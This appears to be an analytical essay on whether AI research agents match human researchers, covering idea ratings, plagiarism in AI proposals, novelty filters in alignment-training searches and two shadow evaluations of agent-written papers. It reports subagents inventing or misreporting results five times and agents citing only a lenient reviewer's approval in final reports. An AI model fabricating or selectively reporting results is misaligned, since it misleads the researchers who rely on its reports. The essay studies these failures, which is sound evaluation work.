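After execution, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four criteria. This is good evidence that the AI ideas' advantage disappeared, but the evidence that it reversed is weaker. When each project is given one average score, none of the differences after execution is statistically significant. Si and colleagues find significant human leads on every criterion except novelty when they count each review separately, but four or five reviews of the same project are not independent evidence.

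Luck may also explain some of the fall. The 24 AI ideas that researchers carried out had an average expected effectiveness of 6.00, compared with 5.48 for all 49 in the main AI condition. If reviewers had been generous to those 24, their scores would tend to fall on a second grading even if the ideas hadn't changed. Measuring both groups' falls from their full-sample averages cuts the difference between the falls in effectiveness from 1.83 points to about 1.0. That correction is probably too large, since some of the higher scores must have been deserved, but it still leaves a substantial difference.

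Differences between the researchers who carried out the projects don't seem to explain the result. Reviewers rated the two groups almost equally on code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. Researchers with human ideas worked longer, 113 hours compared with 94, but those with AI ideas knew their topics slightly better. Both groups made about three changes per project.

One kind of change, replacing human participants, did affect only AI ideas. The agent often proposed large human studies that the researchers could not afford. One proposal, for adapting a model's answers to different cultures, had excited a reviewer because native speakers would judge the results. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, and a reviewer of the finished paper named this as a weakness. Researchers replaced people in this way in six AI projects, but leaving those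 projects out did not change the conclusions.

A more general cause is that reviewers of proposals had to guess whether a method would work, and often scored it as though it would. One reviewer called an AI idea "pretty hard to predict" but thought it would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. Reviewers of finished projects could see whether the experiments had succeeded. They also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that the first reviewers had mostly overlooked. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) similarly attributes the gap to the ideas and the judge, and rules out changes made during execution as the main cause.

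The comparison covers 43 small prompting projects and a model from mid-2024, so it provides little evidence about the quality of ideas from current models. It also tested each method largely as proposed. In ordinary research, someone whose method fails after 50 hours can change it, and an idea with a poor first version may still lead to useful results. The weakness it found in the judges is less likely to be outdated, because reviewers of any proposal have to imagine the results.

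### Novel ideas that someone had already published

An idea can also seem novel because the reviewer has not read the paper it resembles. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to assume that 50 AI-written research documents contained plagiarism and to look for the sources. Of these, 36 were new proposals from a slightly cheaper version of the agent used by Si and colleagues, four were examples that Si and colleagues had published, and ten were papers by another system, The AI Scientist.

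The experts used a five-point scale. A 5 meant every part of the method corresponded to a part of one or two earlier papers, and a 4 meant the document had taken much of its method from two or three. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the earlier papers' authors to check these scores. Twelve documents, or 24%, still had a 4 or 5 after those authors confirmed the overlap. The figure was 36% when it included cases in which the authors could not be reached.

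Two of the four published examples were among the confirmed cases. One proposed measuring a model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph" of its answers. An earlier paper used the same technique under the name "weighted adjacency matrix", and its authors confirmed the match. The experts in the original study had given this proposal an average overall score of 6, well above the average for either group.

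The agent's plagiarism check discarded only about 1% of proposals. To test this kind of check, Gupta and Pruthi had a language model disguise 480 existing papers as new proposals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 89% of the copies when it was given the original, but only 51% when it had to search for the original itself. The human reviewers presumably also found it harder to find a source than to recognise a copy.

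Overlap at the confirmed rate could account for the AI ideas' entire lead in novelty. Without The AI Scientist, the confirmed cases are nine of 40, or 22.5%. If the same share of the AI ideas in the first study deserved a novelty score of 2 instead of the average 5.62, the AI average would fall to 4.81, just below the human 4.86.

But that calculation leaves the human scores unchanged, and nobody searched the human proposals for plagiarism with the same suspicion. Reviewers had described some of them as small changes to known methods, so a determined search would probably have found overlaps there too. Experts who expect plagiarism may also overreport it. In four cases, the researchers whose work had supposedly been copied lowered the score by two points or more. Gupta and Pruthi show convincingly that ordinary reviewers miss close precedents, but without a control group of human proposals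 they cannot show that AI ideas have more of them than human ideas do.

Reviewers in the execution study were not checking for plagiarism either, but they read finished papers and rated the AI ideas about a point less novel than the first reviewers had. This fits the objection, although disappointing results could also have made the ideas seem less original.

### Novelty scores for training methods

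The August 2026 study of alignment failures, in which agents' best methods outscored the recruited researchers' ideas, also measured novelty. Chen and colleagues gave AI judges web search and told them to look for earlier work before awarding a high score. The judges rated only the core of each training method, ignoring its complexity and whether it worked. They used two scales from 1 to 100:

- dissimilarity, or how much the method differs from anything in the literature
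- surprise, or how unlikely a researcher who knew the literature would be to think of it

A method can score high on one scale and low on the other. For example, an obvious combination of two techniques may be unlike anything published because nobody has bothered to try it. Three Claude models scored each idea twice, and Chen and colleagues averaged the six scores.

These instructions address a known weakness. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that language models reviewing papers concentrate on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than experts do. The judges were still from the same model family as the agents, and Chen and colleagues do not report checking the judges against human ratings of novelty.

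Without a filter for surprise, the agents' ideas were about as novel as the human ones. The agents' winning method for sycophancy scored 39, compared with 36 for the human ideas, and for power seeking the scores were 42 and 41. Chen and colleagues then repeated the search on these two failures, but let an agent train a model only if a judge rated its proposal above 60 for surprise. Agents could resubmit rejected proposals without limit, so some may have passed because the judge happened to rate them leniently.

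| Failure | Winner's novelty, without and with the filter | Score on the benchmarks | Safety in simulated conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 39, 64 | Better with the filter | Worse with the filter |
| Power seeking | 42, 66 | About the same | Much better with the filter |

The last column comes from the Petri audit. On sycophancy, the novel method scored higher on the benchmarks that the agents were trying to improve but was barely safer than the untrained model in the audit. On power seeking, novelty brought no gain on the benchmarks but a large one in the audit. Each failure had only one filtered search, so either result could be due to chance in that search. Together they give no reason to expect more novel methods to work better, though the power-seeking result is a good reason to try some.

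### Thirty runs that began with a human idea

A good idea could also be valuable as a starting point, even if its first version fails. Chen and colleagues tested this by giving an agent one of the recruited researchers' ideas in each of 30 new runs. The agent had to implement the idea faithfully, then improve it, and could abandon it after a fair trial. In another 30 runs on the same failures, the agent chose its own direction. The two groups of runs reached similar scores.

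Giving agents a variety of human ideas did not help either. On jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues compared teams of five agents that received no human idea, one shared idea or five different ones, with seven runs of each. The teams with five ideas explored more kinds of method at first, but the difference disappeared after about 20 methods. All three kinds of team then settled on much the same approach, and the teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead.

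The comparison tests whether a person needs to set the direction, as Chen and colleagues point out. It cannot show that human ideas no longer help agents, because agents in both groups read the literature survey and so had access to years of human ideas, with one group having a single additional idea.

The deception results show that the extra idea might add little. The best human proposal and the agents' best method both train the model on its own unpressured answers, and both cite the same earlier paper on this kind of training. An agent given the human proposal would have learned little that it could not find in the survey.

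The survey seems to have been useful. When Chen and colleagues removed it from a search on sycophancy, the best method closed 20.7% of the gap to a perfect score, down from 29.4% with it. Each condition had only one run, so the difference may be partly chance, but it suggests that human ideas from the literature helped.

The starting ideas also varied in quality. Nine of the 30 concerned social bias or reward hacking, where every human idea had scored zero, so they may have been poor starting points. A better test would run agents with and without the literature survey and, in each case, with and without a human idea. If the idea helped only the agents without the survey, that would suggest it repeated what was already in the literature. To learn whether the best researchers can still give useful direction, an evaluator would also need their unpublished ideas.

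### How well a rating predicts a result

The execution study gives the most direct evidence on whether an idea's score as a proposal predicts its score as a finished project. In most cases, the two scores correlated only weakly. For the AI ideas, the correlation on excitement was moderately negative, so choosing the proposals rated most exciting would have been worse than choosing at random.

Ratings are especially risky for comparing people with agents. Suppose that

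rating = quality + b + noise

where b is the amount by which reviewers overrate ideas from one source. More reviewers reduce the noise, but they leave b unchanged. If b is larger for AI ideas than for human ones, the measured advantage is too high by the difference, however many experts take part. In the two studies by Si and colleagues, the advantage fell by between 1.0 and 1.8 points once there were results to grade. All of the original leads were smaller than that.

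Ratings that predict quality only weakly can still help in choosing among ideas from a single source. If ratings have a correlation r with eventual quality, picking the top-rated of k ideas gains about r × e_k standard deviations over a random choice, where e_k is again the gain from taking the best of k. If r is 0.2, the top-rated of 20 ideas would be about 0.37 standard deviations better than average. Carrying out two random ideas and keeping the better one would gain 0.56, if graders could tell which was better.

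Ratings take much less time than projects, though. Reviews in the first study took 32 minutes on average, so three reviews of each of the 20 proposals would take 32 hours, while a second project would take about 103. Screening proposals is therefore sensible when projects take a long time, as long as nobody treats the scores as results. It makes less sense for the agents in the August 2026 study, which could train a model on a new idea in about half an hour.

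## Open-ended questions graded by the researchers who posed them

Experts have to grade answers to open-ended questions because no program can score them. Some developers have submitted agents' papers to conferences, where reviewers grade them without knowing who wrote them. Kirgis and colleagues instead took questions from two unpublished papers and asked the researchers who wrote those papers to grade the agents' answers.

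### Blind peer review as a test of agents

Blind review provides a human baseline, because the reviewers grade people's papers at the same time and by the same standard. Papers by AI agents have passed blind review several times. Sakana AI submitted three papers by its system The AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. ČT24's *AI poprvé napsala vědeckou studii, která prošla recenzním řízením* (2026) reports that the reviewers knew an AI might have written some of the submissions, but not which ones. They gave one of the three papers scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance. Sakana AI then withdrew it, as it had agreed beforehand.

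Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) describes four papers by Carl, a system from the company Autoscience Institute. Reviewers accepted three, though people had contributed to the papers to varying degrees. Another system, Intology's Zochi, got a paper into the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. People helped prepare that manuscript and answer the reviewers.

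Kirgis and colleagues object that an acceptance says little about how reliably a system does good research. Generating a paper costs little, so a developer can submit many, announce the acceptances and never mention the rejections. If each paper has an independent chance a of acceptance, then

P(at least one of n accepted) = 1 − (1 − a)^n

If each paper a system submits has a 10% chance of acceptance, at least one of ten will be accepted 65% of the time. This is another case of the best-of-k rule, except that outsiders may not know k, the number of papers submitted. Sakana AI and Autoscience reported rejections as well as acceptances, but no conference requires this.

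The reviewers' decisions also depend partly on luck. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. The second figure follows from the first if each committee accepts 25% of submissions, because each then accepts 12.5% of all submissions that the other rejects, which is half of its acceptances. Committees that accepted papers at random at that rate would disagree on 37.5% of them. Peer review is therefore better than chance, but a single acceptance is weak evidence of a paper's quality.

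### The two shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues published their alternative, the shadow evaluation, in July 2026 and revised the paper in August. An agent works on the research question from an unpublished paper, and the researchers who wrote that paper grade the agent's work. The agent can't look up their findings, and the graders have spent months on the question, whereas a conference reviewer may spend a few hours. Because the researchers chose the question, the agent doesn't have to find a good one.

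Both questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The Personas paper, by a team that included researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, is about whether a language model's personality can be split into separate traits. The agent had to measure and control such traits by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. It also had to examine whether the traits could be combined and test their effect on a behaviour it had not trained directly.

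The TabPFN paper, by a team that included University of Toronto researchers, concerns models that make predictions from a table of examples without retraining. The accuracy of these models can drop unnoticed when new data differ from the examples. The agent had to design a method to detect such drops without the correct answers for the new data, and without raising an alarm when the data changed harmlessly. The method also had to depend on something particular to these models, so that it would not work as well on other kinds.

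The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, helped set the budgets and graded the results. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. The agent had $3,000 for model calls, GPU credits and full web access, and it could start subagents. One subagent acted as a reviewer and saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. Three outside AI tools could also review drafts.

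People intervened three times. They worked around an OpenClaw bug that kept crashing the sessions. They extended the deadline from five days to six because the agents had submitted papers that their own reviewer rated as weak rejects, along with plans for what they would do with more time. They also asked for a rewrite because the papers were almost unreadable.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
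| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The TabPFN agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none improved on methods that ignore the model's internals, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent then proposed a general-purpose alarm that uses only the model's predictions. It beat two published methods on artificially altered data, but its AUROC was 0.76 there and only 0.60 on real data (guessing gives 0.5). Nguyen also thought other researchers had already published the method.

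The Personas agent picked five traits, such as formal and cheerful, without giving a good reason. Its main measure of a trait was the share of words from a list for that trait. David Africa, the grader, pointed out that this could be circular, since the agent had trained the model on text full of such words. In the agent's own comparison, changing weights worked no better than an existing method of adjusting the model's internal activity when both had the same capacity, which left little reason to use the new method. Africa did find one result significant: a model could pick up the style of a misaligned model without giving harmful answers, which he had not expected from earlier research.

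### The engineering

The agents did all the engineering the projects required. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and used hundreds of hours of GPU time. When four rented machines kept crashing, the TabPFN agent traced the crashes to a missing directory. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case before the final draft. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents started with more marketable claims but dropped them when the experiments did not support them.

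This was better than the evaluators' collaborators had expected. Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve of them before sharing any results. Nine of the eleven who answered the question expected at least one agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve, but neither did. Six expected invented results, and seven expected selective reporting.

Reliable engineering is useful to a research team even if the agent's papers are bad, but there is a limit to how much time it can save. In their essay on the study, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, apply Amdahl's law, a formula from computing. If agents speed up a share f of the work by a factor s and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by

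1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If agents do the engineering a hundred times as fast, a project goes about twice as fast when engineering is half of the work and about nine times as fast when it is 90%. Nobody has a good figure for engineering's share of the work, f, and it probably varies a great deal between projects.

### How the projects went wrong

The evaluators spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs and identified five recurring failures, the first being poor judgement about what makes research publishable. Both graders found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents rejected these hypotheses after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. They had started with the most ambitious hypothesis, so each hasty rejection left them with a less interesting one. The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach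 after five.

The agents also responded unimaginatively to criticism, adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Their own reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the faults that the human graders later found. Like Africa, it called the five traits "hand-picked". Part of the problem was that the reviewer listed fatal faults among minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. One outside tool was much more lenient than the others and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

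Both agents reran experiments and added checks, but neither abandoned its project and started again. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then used the more than 100 hours it had left to support the claim that no approach of this kind could work. The rules may have encouraged this, because the agent had to produce a paper and could not report that it had nothing worth publishing.

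Neither agent made good use of its $3,000 budget. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that they spent $1,130 and $1,235, or about 38% and 41%. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer rejected the paper again.

The agents' last failure was losing track of their instructions. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Each agent also had one paid credit for the best outside reviewing tool, and one agent never used it.

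These five points describe what happened and are not separate causes. An agent with a clear idea of what a good paper requires would probably also have known when to start again and found a use for the remaining money. The study's coauthors disagree about whether the underlying problem is a lack of creativity, poor reasoning or a tendency to fixate on a first idea. The answer affects how to fix the problem, because better notes and reminders might stop an agent from forgetting instructions but would not make it more inventive.

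### The same question with GPT-5.6 Sol

Kirgis and colleagues then gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, with the same budgets. Whenever this agent stopped early, a program had another copy of the model review the draft and then sent the agent back to work.

The result was similar. The experiments were too small to settle much, the draft made no new contribution and its figures were badly formatted. The agent did find and use a real dataset in which the data had shifted, which the Claude agents had almost never done. It also recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result honestly. Kirgis and colleagues describe the draft's faults but give no scores from the original authors.

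They count this run as reproducing the poor awareness of resources, but GPT-5.6 Sol spent its money too quickly. It used up the $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It had spent most of the money on trying hypotheses and began to scale up its best candidate too late. A larger budget might therefore have helped this agent, whereas the Claude agents did not spend the budget they had.

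### From two rejections to a general claim

The title of Kapoor and Narayanan's essay makes a general claim about agents, while the paper describes its results as early evidence. Drawing the general claim from the rejections requires assuming that the two questions are typical of open-ended research, that the graders were fair, that the scaffold let the model perform as well as it could, and that the models tested represent current ones.

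#### Two questions

The two rejections, taken as yes-or-no outcomes, show very little about how often the agent succeeds. The surveyed collaborators' median estimate of the chance of a weak accept or better was 30%. If each paper had that chance and the outcomes were independent, both would fail 49% of the time. An agent that succeeded on three out of four questions would still fail on both about 6% of the time.

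Kirgis and colleagues accept that the sample is small, but reply that careful grading takes experts days for each paper and that the same failures appeared in all five of their runs. Two of the five were earlier trials on the same questions, in which Claude Opus 4.8 ran without extended reasoning. I think this is a good reply for these two questions, because the scores were far below acceptance and the reasons can be found in the logs. But both questions come from empirical machine learning, and the result may not hold for others. The authors say that agents might do better on incremental questions that need less creativity.

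Theory may be different too. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of agents, mostly running newer models, only a topic, some papers and an instruction to keep working. The agents wrote paper-length drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira have found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but they estimate a full review would take them months, and they don't yet know how much of the work is new. Independent experts would have to grade these drafts before anyone could compare them with the two rejections.

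#### Graders with their own answers

Africa and Nguyen, both coauthors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had his own answer to the question. Alongside his review, Africa added a comment that he said he would leave out of a real review. He wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", which shows that he had his own paper in mind. Nguyen wrote that he knew from experience that the TabPFN agent's signals don't work. A reviewer without that experience might have learned more from the negative result and scored it higher.

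Some members of the core team have argued that runaway self-improvement by AI is unlikely to come soon, and they say this view could have affected the study's design and interpretation. They recruited coauthors with other views and would like to have "adversarial collaborators" in future studies.

Kirgis and colleagues defend their grading by saying that the papers were unambiguously poor and that other experts can judge for themselves from the released material. The AI reviews partly support this, since most of them also rejected the drafts, and for many of the same reasons. But the reviewing subagent mostly gave a weak reject where the human reviewers gave a reject or strong reject. Its accuracy is also unknown, because it never reviewed a good paper and so can't be told apart from a reviewer that rejects everything.

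Graders who had not written the original paper would have no answer of their own to defend. Kirgis and colleagues mention a study by Ahmed and colleagues (2026) that used such graders in the natural sciences. But that study took its questions from published papers, so agents might have been able to find the answers.

#### The scaffold

Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese republication of a *Nature* news report, mentions experts who thought the system had too few guardrails and that a stricter scaffold would solve some of the problems. Eight of the twelve surveyed collaborators had said in advance that, if the agents failed, a better scaffold might change the result, and three more were sure it would.

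The OpenClaw bug is one reason to take this seriously. It forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, and the agent lost some of what it had in memory each time. Kirgis and colleagues argue that the restarts mattered little because the two papers did not differ in quality. The TabPFN paper scored one point lower, but the papers addressed different questions and had different graders, so the gap doesn't show whether the restarts mattered.

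Their better arguments are that Codex, which doesn't have this bug, gave similar results, and that a similar OpenClaw agent with an older Claude model had built and released a phone app on its own. They also had Claude Fable 5 rewrite the scaffold after the early trials, with little success. But the Codex run changed the model and the scaffold together, and the team spent less time adapting that scaffold. A reader of Kapoor and Narayanan's essay commented that keeping track of a budget or deciding when to stop exploring may depend on the scaffold as much as on the model.

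ScientistTwo, Google's research pipeline, is the strongest evidence that the scaffold matters, because it runs on the same Claude model and reviewers rated its papers about as highly as accepted ones. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that it beat the published method on 86 of 107 problems. It cost about $3,800 per problem on average, not much more than the agents in the shadow evaluations could spend on model calls. But each of its problems came with a program that scores results, so its agents could always tell whether a change had helped. The other two agents found that hardest to judge. Running ScientistTwo on the Personas and TabPFN questions would show how much of its success depends on having a scoring program.

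More structure may not help, though. Gusev and Bernal Neira spent months building tools to direct their agents and concluded that the structure had mostly hindered the work.

#### Newer models

Developers have since released stronger models than the two Kirgis and colleagues tested. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that a failure is evidence only about the model that failed, on that date. They point to Terminal-Bench Science, a set of 70 tasks from real scientific work, such as fitting models and running simulations. Claude Opus 4.8 completes 10% of these tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol completes 22%. Their successors, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, complete 53% and 65%, according to their developers.

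This large improvement may be in the kind of work that the agents in the shadow evaluations could already do. Studies of newer models on more open tasks are less encouraging. In October 2026, Lee and colleagues found that none of 135 papers by nine agents, including one that ran on GPT-6 Astra, met all the conditions that scientists had set.

*rTaste* (2026) tests an earlier stage of research. An agent reads a recent paper, chooses a question inspired by it and runs a small experiment, and three reviewers classify the result. The models included Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Of the experiments, 66% built on the paper, 24% checked one of its claims and 5% opened a direction that the paper only suggested. The agents also made similar choices. For one paper, the four larger models, each run under two conditions, put the same check first on all eight lists. People planning a quick follow-up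 probably also build on the paper most of the time, but eight people would be less likely to all start with the same idea.

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose their own questions and wrote five papers, which two AI models then reviewed. Both reviewers rated the papers much higher for correctness (4.4 and 3.8 out of 5) than for novelty (3.0 and 2.2). Gemini 4 Argon, one of the reviewers, rated all five good enough for a workshop and none clearly good enough for a main conference. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a similar pattern in the alphaXiv experiment, in which hundreds of agents wrote and reviewed papers. According to Maier, the agents were reliable checkers when they ran the code but had few new ideas.

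So the weakness that Kirgis and colleagues found probably persists in the newer models, though none of these studies repeats their test. They plan to run it on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Their first study left out Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in AI research. It would also be useful to test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 on the original two questions, provided the agent could not find the Personas paper, which is now public.

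### The missing human team

No human researchers spent six days on the two questions for comparison with the agents. The agents' papers had to meet the standard of a top conference, which the original teams had tried to reach over months and with far more computing. Those teams' papers had been submitted but not yet accepted when the agents did their work, and NeurIPS committees disagree often enough that even good submissions can be rejected.

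Gusev and Bernal Neira write that the agent had "the same starting point as two human teams", but it did not have the same amount of time. Giving the human side the same money as the agents would make it even less like those teams. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid safety researchers, $3,000 buys 20 hours of work. The amounts that the Claude agents actually spent would buy about eight hours, and few people would expect one researcher to produce a NeurIPS paper in a single working day.

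In reply to the objection about time, Kirgis and colleagues say they expect that more time would have produced a longer paper with the same faults. Neither Claude agent used its whole budget, and the graders criticized the choice of data and the reasoning, not the number of experiments. The original authors had also helped to set the computing budget, and the agents had to answer only one question from each paper. This reply is plausible and gives good reason to doubt that the agents simply ran out of time, but it does not show what people would have done in the same six days. A researcher under that pressure might also pick a convenient dataset and drop a good idea too early.

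A control would need researchers who know the field but have not worked on the question. They would get six days, web access, and the same instructions and computing resources as the agents. Someone would then rewrite all the papers in one style, as Si and colleagues did with research proposals. The researchers who posed the question would grade the papers without knowing which came from people and which from agents. This would also remove most of any bias from knowing that a paper comes from an AI, but graders could still prefer their own approach.

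The agents' two papers averaged 1.5 out of 6. The table sets this against four possible averages for the human papers.

| Human average | Measured advantage of agents | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | −3 | People can do publishable work in six days, and the agents lack something that people have |
| 2.5 | −1 | People do better, but the deadline explains much of the agents' shortfall |
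| 1.5 | 0 | Six days is too short for either side, and the rejections say little about agents in particular |
| 1.0 | +0.5 | Agents are slightly ahead on a short budget, as they were in the two-hour results on RE-Bench |

I suspect the second row is close to the truth. Good researchers would probably have noticed that a handful of failed signals can't prove a general claim, but few would have produced a complete and convincing paper in six days.

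The human control group would not need to be very large. If scores vary by about one point between papers of the same kind, a test would need around 16 papers in each group to reliably detect a one-point difference, but only a few to detect a three-point difference. One researcher working eight hours a day for six days would cost $7,200 at $150 an hour, so 16 would cost about $115,000. The graders' time may be harder to get, since a single careful review can take days. The evaluator would also have to decide whether people can use AI tools. A person with these tools could delegate the engineering, which the agents did well, and spend the week on the decisions the agents got wrong.

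A cheaper alternative to recruiting people would be for the original teams to reconstruct, from their notes and code, what they had after their first six days of work. This would show whether they too began with small artificial datasets, and how long they took to move on from them. The comparison would not be fair, though, because those teams chose their own question and did not have to finish a paper in a week.

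Even if a person and an agent tied after six days, their papers could differ in how much more work would improve them. Both might score 1.5, the person's because it is unfinished and the agent's because the agent has settled on a weak claim. Another month of work would then help the person's paper far more. An evaluator could test for this by letting both continue for four weeks and grading their papers again.
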